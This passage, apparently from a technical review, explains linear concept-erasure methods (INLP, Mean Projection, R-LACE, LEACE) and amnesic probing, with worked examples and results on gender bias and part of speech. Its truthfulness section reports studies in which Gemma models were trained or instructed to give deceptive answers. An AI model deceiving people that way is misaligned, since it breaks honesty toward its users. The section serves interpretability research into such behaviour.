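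A single round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w. Two words that lean equally far towards "he" along w stay exactly as far apart, while a strongly male word and a strongly female word may move much closer together. The orthogonal projection also moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. But this holds only for one round and one classifier, so the whole sequence may do more damage than necessary.

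### Two rounds that delete everything

A small example with invented numbers shows how the rounds can go wrong. Take two equally large groups of points in a plane, with averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each group the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1:

Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]

On average the groups differ only in the first coordinate, so one might expect the best classifier to look at nothing else. However, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together within each group. If both are high, the first may be high by chance. If the first is high and the second is low, the point more probably belongs to the first group. The best linear classifier takes advantage of this. Its direction is the inverse of Σ multiplied by the difference between the averages:

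Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] (2, 0) = (4, −2)

This points along (2, −1). If each group is normally distributed, the classifier is right for 92% of the points, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate.

Now project out (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. The average of the first group becomes

(1, 0) − (2/5)(2, −1) = (0.2, 0.4)

and the average of the second becomes (−0.2, −0.4). They still differ by (0.4, 0.8), and a new classifier can identify the group 61% of the time, so INLP needs a second round. But all the points now lie on one line, in the direction (1, 2). The second classifier has to use that direction, and projecting it out moves every point to (0, 0). The group is now impossible to predict, and so is everything else.

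Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so two rounds would not erase everything in them. Still, the example shows that the best direction for predicting a concept can be a poor one to remove.

### Gender in word vectors

For their first experiment, the team took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" along the he − she direction as male and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, then added 7,500 neutral words. They ran INLP for 35 rounds with a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. They used the he − she direction only to label the words, and INLP then removed any direction that helped to predict those labels.

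A linear classifier separated male from female words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds, which is about chance. Much of the improvement over earlier methods came from learning the directions. Projecting out the ten hand-picked pair differences had left accuracy at 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. In the clustering part of Gonen and Goldberg's test, a score for how well two k-means clusters matched the gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%, so the clusters no longer revealed the labels.

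After INLP, a neural network with one hidden layer could still recover a word's gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy. The team expected this, since INLP aims to stop only linear classifiers. They also reported in a footnote that the curved-boundary classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. But Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, used the same training and test words and found that a classifier of this type recovered gender after INLP with 94.4% accuracy. Although different classifier settings may explain the disagreement, the neural network's result is enough to show that non-linear traces survive.

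Iskander and colleagues then extended the method to remove such traces. In each round, they train a neural network instead of a linear classifier and move every vector towards the curved boundary where the network cannot tell which class it belongs to. With a linear classifier, this procedure is the same as INLP. With a neural network, it reduced the accuracy of the curved-boundary classifier to 69.9%, well below 94.4% but still far above chance.

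INLP did little to change which words were near each other. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test on the occupations, the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A linear classifier can be at chance even when this correlation is high, because the classifier has to separate all the words with one flat boundary, while the neighbour test picks up many small groups of related words.

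The edit changed the nearest neighbours of some first names, from "Richard" to "Pattinson" for "Robert" and from "Anna" to "Hagia" for "Sophia". For 40 randomly chosen words, most of the neighbours still looked sensible. Surprisingly, the vectors improved on SimLex-999, a standard test that compares the similarity of word vectors with human judgments of similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. The team suggested that many words have a large gender component that plays no part in how people judge similarity, but did not test this explanation.

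### Predicting occupations from biographies

The team next tried INLP on a classifier that might affect people's prospects. They used the dataset on which Prost and colleagues had tested hard debiasing. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for *Bias in Bios* (2019) by searching a public archive of web pages for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The number of biographies per occupation ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The classifier predicts each person's occupation from their biography, with the opening sentence removed because it names the occupation. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies, which limits the data to men and women.

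For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the gap in true positive rate (TPR) by subtracting the men's rate from the women's. One of their classifiers correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −0.165. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly. A recruiter who relied on it to find surgeons would therefore see a group even more male than the profession. The same pattern held across occupations, and the gap tended to be worst for women in occupations where they made up the smallest share.

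Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps but did not close them. In a sample balanced by occupation and gender, a neural network could still predict the person's gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy, using words such as "husband" and "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so many orchestras also put down a carpet.

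INLP fits such a classifier well because the last step of most classification networks is linear. One can train the network as usual, run INLP on the vectors that enter the last layer, and retrain that layer on the edited vectors while leaving the rest unchanged. The aim is to give the last layer no gender information it can use.

Vectors can be guarded across a whole dataset and still reveal gender among nurses, so in each round Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. They compared three ways of representing a biography: a record of which words it contains, the sum of its FastText word vectors, and a vector from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Some pages had disappeared from the web by then, leaving 393,423 biographies. They summarised the gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares over the 28 occupations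 and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than the plain average that Prost and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
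| BERT vectors | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470. For word vectors, it fell to 0.425 with "he" and "she" still in the text, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the names and pronouns.

These results are better than those of hard debiasing, which had made a similar classifier less fair. But a smaller gap doesn't prove that the classifier ignores gender, because a classifier that guessed at random would also have no gap. Some of the reduction could therefore come from lost accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues note that linear guardedness is not equivalent to any of the usual definitions of fairness, although the two tended to improve together in their experiments.

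A second experiment suggests when INLP will greatly reduce accuracy. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether the author wrote in African American English or Standard American English. When each group wrote half of the happy tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When speakers of African American English wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop is expected, because a classifier can score well on such data by guessing from dialect. The rest may have occurred because INLP also removed information about sentiment.

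### Damage to other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such mistakes are likely even in favourable conditions. They consider a representation in which some entries depend on the concept and are enough to predict it perfectly, while the others matter only for the main task. A good probe would use only the concept entries.

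But many training methods also favour a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest points. If the task entries help to separate the points closest to the boundary, giving those entries some weight widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe will then use them even though they don't improve its accuracy. When INLP projects out the probe's direction, it removes part of the task information and leaves part of the concept behind, mixed into the task entries. Later rounds cannot undo this, and each one shrinks the vectors further until, with enough rounds, nothing remains.

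The two-group example shows the same mixing, although for a slightly different reason. Suppose the second coordinate measures professional experience. Before the edit, its average is 0 in both groups, so an employer who ranked applicants by experience alone would treat the groups alike on average. After the first round, the averages are 0.4 and −0.4, so an edit meant to remove group differences has made the same ranking favour one group.

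To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should have left them unchanged. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "no" and "never". Such words occur more often in contradictions, so the two labels are correlated. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy ended below 60%.

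Stopping early avoids the collapse but can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start. The team showed this with an artificial task, finding sentences that contain a number word. The concept was sentence length, which they could change directly to see whether the prediction changed. In a dataset where the number-word and length labels agreed for 80% of the sentences, they stopped INLP when accuracy on the main task began to drop. Changing the length then altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

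Adversarial training has the same problem, since it also relies on a classifier as a proxy for the concept. On the task with contradictions, it only partly reduced the main classifier's reliance on negative words, and it made a classifier that had not relied on them start to do so. The team recommends checking that any removal method does not make a classifier use a concept it had ignored. If the goal is fair decisions, they suggest constraining the predictions instead of editing the representation.

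The experiments by Kumar and colleagues are harsher than the biography test in two ways. First, they kept the main classifier fixed in the experiments described here, whereas the INLP team retrained the last layer. Retraining can adapt that layer to some of the mixing, though it cannot bring back what the projections have deleted. Second, the biography test trained each gender classifier within a single occupation, which removes the correlation between gender and occupation from the classifier's training data. Kumar and colleagues do the same when they need a clean probe for comparison. But this would not help in the two-group example, where the second coordinate has the same average in both groups and the best classifier uses it anyway.

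### One projection instead of many

A simpler solution to the two-group example is to project out the direction (1, 0), because the group averages differ by (2, 0). This deletes only the first coordinate. The second has average 0 and variance 2 in both groups, so if the points follow a normal distribution, nothing can tell the groups apart. This takes one projection instead of the two INLP needed, and it keeps the second coordinate.

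*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes this as a general method, called Mean Projection. For two classes with averages μ₊ and μ₋, it projects out μ₊ − μ₋. The direction found by the support vector machines in INLP depends mainly on the points near the boundary and may not reflect how the bulk of each class is distributed, whereas the averages depend on every point. A few extreme points can pull an average away from the rest, so the paper also describes a version that uses a kind of median. This median is too slow to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of entries.

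On the word vectors, one Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP needed 14 rounds to reach. Mean Projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while INLP changed 43. A small neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy, so non-linear traces remained after this edit as well.

This result also raised doubts about what the later rounds of INLP were doing. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP's improvement on SimLex-999 came mostly between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier was already close to guessing. They then tried one Mean Projection followed by 34 projections in random directions, which gave an average score of 0.478 over 500 repetitions, close to INLP's 0.489. Using 35 random projections alone raised the score from 0.373 to 0.447. The improvement therefore came mostly from having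 fewer dimensions rather than, as the INLP team had suggested, from removing gender.

The case for a single projection is weaker on the biographies, because the researchers calculated a separate difference between men and women for each of the 28 occupations and so removed up to 28 directions, though this is still far fewer than 300. With BERT vectors, Mean Projection gave an accuracy of 75.2% and a gap of 0.083. Their own run of INLP gave 74.7% and 0.065, a somewhat smaller gap than in the original paper. Neither method was clearly better on both measures.

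Mean Projection trains no probe, but the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe still applies unless it calculates the differences between men and women within each occupation. If most of the surgeons in a dataset are men, the difference between the average man and the average woman includes some of the vocabulary of surgery, and removing it would delete information about the job along with the gender. *LEACE* later proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the class averages are equal, and derived the smallest edit that makes them equal.

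Ravfogel and colleagues intended INLP for more than fairness, and their paper's conclusion proposes using it to change the style of a text, separate the different kinds of information in a representation, and make neural networks easier to interpret. Removing other information along with the concept is a particular problem for interpretation. If a model gets worse after the erasure, researchers need to know that losing the concept was the cause, not losing the other information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore recommend Mean Projection over INLP for such experiments.

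## Amnesic probing: erasing a concept to see whether a model uses it (2020–2021)

When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from biographies, they wanted the occupation classifier to keep working as well as before. In the same year, three members of that team, Elazar, Ravfogel and Goldberg, joined Alon Jacovi to run INLP on information that isn't socially sensitive, such as whether a word is a noun. This time they wanted to see whether the erasure hurt performance. If a language model predicts words less well after part-of-speech information is erased, it probably relied on that information. If it predicts them about as well as before, the information probably contributes little. They called the method amnesic probing and published it in a computational linguistics journal in March 2021.

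### The case for intervening

Elazar and colleagues intervened on the model because ordinary probes also find properties that its training task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, compared models whose training task required a property, such as a verb's tense or whether its subject is singular, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

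Erasing the property from the model's vectors avoids the difficulties of editing the input or switching off individual neurons. It is hard to write a sentence whose words have no part of speech, and the number of neuron combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

### The experiment on BERT

BERT represents each word at each of its 12 layers as a vector of 768 numbers. After the last layer, it uses the vector to score every word in its vocabulary. The experiment has four steps:

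1. Run sentences with labelled words through BERT and collect the vectors at one layer, in the main experiments the last.
2. Run INLP on 100,000 of these vectors until a linear classifier is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
3. Apply the resulting projection to the vectors and let BERT finish its computation.
4. Compare its word predictions with the original ones.

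The team measured accuracy and also how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moved. If p(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and q(w) the probability afterwards, the second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w))

It is zero if nothing has changed. The team ran each experiment with the word visible to BERT and again with it hidden, as in BERT's training. BERT names the word correctly 94% of the time when it is visible and 57% of the time when it is hidden.

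Almost any damage to a vector will hurt predictions, so the experiment needs controls. The first control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as the erasure, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the erased label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each edited vector, with a different set for each label, and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

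These are the results with the word visible. A word's "grammatical role" is its relation to another word in the sentence, such as being its subject.

| Property (labels) | Probe accuracy | Constant guess | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
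| Detailed part of speech (45) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech (12) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name (19) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Basic part of speech gave the clearest evidence that BERT uses a concept. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, and restoring the label reversed the drop. The clearest evidence that a model can encode a concept without using it came from phrase boundaries. A linear probe could find them fairly well, but BERT predicted words slightly better after they were erased.

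The restored figures slightly overstate the recovery, because retraining with explicit labels raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been erased. Accuracy is still about five points below that higher baseline for detailed part of speech and more than twenty points below it for grammatical role, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

### How weak is the link between readable and used?

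The paper's best-known result is that probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on a property. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871).

That figure depends heavily on the use of raw probe accuracy, which makes the type of name look like the most readable property. Most words are not names, so always guessing "not a name" is already right 86% of the time. Subtracting the accuracy of the best constant guess from each probe's accuracy changes the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. With only six properties, neither figure is statistically significant. The loss also increases with the number of directions removed, without exception, from 22 directions to 738. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues say that the properties should not be ranked by importance.

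The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that a property can be readable but unused. However, this result covers only BERT's last layer. With the word hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from earlier layers hurt predictions most around layers 5 to 7, so BERT may already have used the information before the last layer.

Part of speech shows a similar mismatch between layers. When the word was visible, probes identified its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing that information did the most harm at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with random removal. A 2023 repeat with *LEACE* also found the largest drop there. Earlier researchers had used probes to argue that BERT handles part of speech in its lower layers. Their probes showed where the information was easy to extract, which need not be where it most affects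 the output.

With the word hidden, erasing part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the team inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. One would expect this if BERT had been using part of speech to decide that a small grammatical word belonged in the gap.

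### If erasure removes too much

To limit the collateral damage from INLP, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six tests with those two methods as well. These are the word accuracies after erasure, again with the word visible and starting from 94.1%:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
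|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

The newer methods needed at most 45 directions, and removing that many at random lowered performance by less than half a point. BERT therefore relies on all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Most of the original drop probably came from other information that INLP had deleted.

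For two properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link there. But the control was flawed. For grammatical role, it removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and because random directions hardly ever overlap, nothing was left of the vectors. Elazar and colleagues had reported the same 4.67% in a hidden-word test whose control removed 820 directions. INLP's directions overlap heavily, and in one of the 2025 runs, 738 of them eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. The control therefore removed more of the vectors than INLP did, so the comparison is little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical role.

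Many researchers have not switched to the better methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 59 papers since 2024 that cite amnesic probing and mention neither alternative.

### If erasure removes too little

The opposite error is to find no effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the property, when some of it survived the erasure. This is less of a concern at BERT's last layer, where only a linear step remains, than in the middle of the network. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the word visible to the model, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had presumably recovered the part of speech from what remained, such as the word's identity.

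The same thing happens with memorised text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) took the direction that a probe used to recognise memorised passages and removed it from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The probe's signal collapsed at that layer and partly returned two layers later. The model still recited the passages, and the typical probability of each word or word fragment fell by at most 11%.

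Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both errors in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They used new, nonlinear probes to score edits from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully the edit changes the target property) and selectivity (how well it leaves other properties alone). Their test sentences resembled "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose "locks" or "lock". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of "keys". At its best setting, INLP scored 0.78 for selectivity but only 0.33 for completeness.

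For a property with two values, their completeness score is 1 − 2δ, where δ is how far the probe's probability for either value is from one half. A score of 0.33 means that after erasure the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. The score does not depend on whether that value was correct, so a probe that is confidently wrong counts as evidence of incomplete erasure.

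Canby and colleagues suggest that the low score may arise because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and the probes had not been trained on vectors like the erased ones. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector across the boundary, so that a singular subject looks plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. *LIBERTy* (2026), which compares ways of explaining language models' decisions, raises the same objection to erasing gender or occupation, and tests erasure only on medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. Switching a property's value is therefore often the clearer experiment, though it shows what the model does with a different value rather than with none.

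### What a test of truthfulness would need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety that Elazar helped to write, includes amnesic probing. Safety researchers are more interested in whether a model's answers depend on what is true than in nouns. The same experiment could address that question, but only with a model that represents truth and acts on it.

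Truth can be erased from a model only if the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Training on text can produce this distinction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which statements come in pairs, and the two statements in a pair tend to be both true or both corrupted. A model that represents whether the first statement is true can predict the second more accurately, so training on prediction encourages the model to represent truth even though this is not an explicit goal.

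Erasing a model's representation of truth will change nothing if its answers do not depend on that representation, as with phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. Even if they do depend on it, erasure may not make the model more honest. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for telling it to an ally and giving a rival the opposite. One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the rival a false answer every time, yet a linear probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival recovered the true bit perfectly.

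A model that is wrong every time needs the truth as much as an honest model does, so erasing the bit everywhere should make it guess instead. But Jayabahu tested only whether the bit was readable. Erasing it at one position might have no effect, because the model could look it up again in the prompt.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did intervene on a model in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They instructed a Gemma model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, split its activations into thousands of separate features, and compared the features that mattered most to a truth probe with those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% were the same. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "true"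 to "false", regardless of whether the statement was true, and accuracy did not improve.

The choice of which representation of truth to erase also matters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used INLP to find a general direction that separates true from false across many subjects, and narrow ones that do so only within one. They then tried steering, adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be only a blend of narrow ones, and that the narrow ones are what affect the model's answers. In that case, erasing the general direction alone could have little effect even on a model that relies on truth in every subject.

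## LEACE: an exact formula for linear erasure (2023)

INLP needed hundreds of directions to remove gender from BERT's vectors, and nobody knew how many of them were necessary. *LEACE*, a paper at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, answered this for linear erasure with a formula for the smallest edit that works. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI wrote it with five others, including Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP paper. They tried the formula on both established uses of erasure, reducing gender bias in BERT's vectors and testing how much language models rely on parts of speech.

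### Erasure as a game

A year earlier, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) had shown that removing a single direction could be enough. It described erasure as a two-player game. One player picks the linear classifier that predicts the concept with the least error, and the other picks a projection that makes this error as large as possible while deleting only a fixed number of directions.

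For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP deletes the direction that the regression uses to make its prediction, and the two usually differ. In the two-group example used earlier to show how INLP can go wrong, they are (1, 0) and (2, −1). For classifiers the team found no exact solution, so their method, R-LACE, improves the classifier and the projection in alternating small steps. They tested it on the biographies, using BERT vectors that they had first reduced to 300 dimensions:

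| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. R-LACE therefore achieved the same result as INLP by removing one direction instead of about 100, and it hardly affected the occupation classifier.

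R-LACE had less effect on fairness. When the team trained BERT itself on the occupation task before applying R-LACE, the method reduced the gender classifier's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the TPR gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between predicting gender and the TPR gap was not clear-cut.

### Why equal averages are enough

R-LACE finds its projection by trial and improvement, with no proof that it is the best possible one. *LEACE* starts from an exact test of whether a set of vectors is linearly guarded.

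The INLP team had defined linear guardedness by accuracy. *LEACE* defines it by a loss, a numerical penalty for poor predictions. The loss must be convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. One example is the log loss, which logistic regression minimises. The vectors guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

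The theorem is that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector. For gender, the average vector for men must equal the average vector for women.

To see why equal averages are enough, call the shared average μ and take any linear score w·x + b. Jensen's inequality says that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. Within each class z, then,

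average of ℓ(w·x + b, z) ≥ ℓ(w·μ + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that ignores x and always gives the score w·μ + b. Since μ is the same for every class, this one score does at least as well as the linear classifier in every class.

Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose that two classes have different averages, μ₁ and μ₀, and that class 1 makes up a share p of the data. The best constant guess under log loss gives class 1 a probability of p. Now add a small multiple ε of (μ₁ − μ₀)·x to the score. The average loss changes by approximately

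−ε p(1 − p) ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

This is negative whenever the averages differ, so the new classifier beats the constant guess.

Mean Projection already made the class averages equal. *LEACE* proved that no weaker condition is enough and gave several equivalent ways to state the equal-averages condition. One is that the vectors have zero covariance with the label. Another is that every linear score has the same average in every class, a version of a fairness criterion called statistical parity.

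On guarded data, a linear classifier can be more accurate than a constant guess even though it cannot achieve a lower loss. In the earlier example of four points at the corners of a square, both classes average (0, 0), so the points are guarded. A line that cuts off one corner still classifies three of the four correctly. Logistic regression would not find that line, because a constant guess has the lowest log loss on these points.

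### The smallest edit

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE is the affine edit that makes them equal with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. An affine edit multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

For two classes, the formula takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the data have an average of zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let s be the difference between the two class averages. The edit subtracts some linear function of x. To cancel s, the amount it subtracts must differ between the classes by s on average. Any part of the subtraction at right angles to s would change the vectors without helping, so the best edit has the form

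r(x) = x − (v·x)s, with v·s = 1

The mean squared change is then ‖s‖² vᵀΣv. The v that makes this as small as possible is

v = Σ⁻¹s / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The best least-squares classifier also uses the direction Σ⁻¹s. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the classifier's direction but makes its change along the difference between the averages. INLP uses the classifier's direction for both steps, and Mean Projection uses the difference between the averages for both.

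*LEACE* writes the same edit as a projection between two changes of scale. With W = Σ^(−1/2) and u = Ws / ‖Ws‖,

r(x) = W⁻¹(I − uuᵀ)Wx

Multiplying by W "whitens" the data, stretching and squeezing it until it has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. An ordinary projection then removes the difference between the class averages, and multiplying by W⁻¹ restores the original scale. If the data do not average zero, one subtracts the average first and adds it back at the end. Erasing a concept with k values requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

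In the two-group example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so s = (2, 0). The covariance of both groups together is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

This gives v = (0.5, −0.25), and therefore

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂)(2, 0) = (0.5x₂, x₂)

The mean squared change is 1.5. Orthogonal projection would give (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2.0. LEACE changes the data less because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together, and 0.5x₂ is the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. Both methods give the two groups the same average, since x₂ has the same average in both groups.

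The vectors (0.5x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) contain the same information, so a new classifier could learn equally well from either. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their results make identical predictions, provided that training has a single best solution and does not penalize large weights. The smaller edit helps when the next step in the computation stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model, because that step receives vectors closer to the ones it was trained on.

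### The gap after retraining

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the true-positive-rate gap of an existing occupation classifier from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the team retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which erased about two thirds of the improvement.

Holstege and colleagues' result implies that another projection deleting the same direction would have left much the same gap after retraining. The new classifier drew on other information in the vectors that it could use differently for men and women. The remaining gap is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns predicting gender across all biographies, while the TPR gap compares men and women within each occupation.

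A developer could avoid the problem by leaving the classifier unchanged, but someone who publishes edited vectors can't control what others train on them.

### Scrubbing every layer

*LEACE* also repeated the amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech in BERT. INLP removed 360 of 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Removing fewer dimensions leaves much less room for damage to other information, which was the main weakness of the original experiment.

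Another weakness was that later layers could recover a concept after it was removed from an earlier one. The team therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The procedure runs a large sample of text through the model, fits LEACE to the vectors that enter the first layer, and edits them. It then passes the edited vectors through that layer, fits a new edit to the output, and repeats this for each remaining layer. The order matters because each edit changes the averages and covariances at later layers, so an edit fitted to the original vectors would no longer be exact.

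The team scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA from Meta and Pythia from EleutherAI. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode one byte of text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
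| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech made every model much worse, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use part-of-speech information, and the experiment extends amnesic probing from BERT to models that generate text.

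The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends Mean Projection to concepts with more than two values. At any one layer, it deletes the same directions as LEACE, but by orthogonal projection. Both methods therefore remove the same linear information from a given set of vectors. SAL still did far more damage, probably because it moves the vectors further from what the next layer was trained to process.

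LEACE moves them too, so some of its effect may have the same cause. After LEACE, the largest Pythia model did worse than a baseline that uses only how common each word is. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model perform that badly.

### What a non-linear classifier can still find

When the classes have equal averages, a non-linear classifier can still use other differences between them, such as their spread or shape. After R-LACE removed gender from word vectors, two kinds of non-linear classifier still recovered it with over 90% accuracy.

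In a larger test, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models produce for photographs of faces. The researchers then tried to recover attributes such as smiling, and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, because averages estimated from one sample do not match another sample exactly. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

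An even smaller edit is possible if the concept label of every vector is known during editing. This edit subtracts from each vector the amount by which its class average differs from the overall average. EleutherAI published this variant as Oracle LEACE and warned that it can let non-linear classifiers recover more information about the concept.

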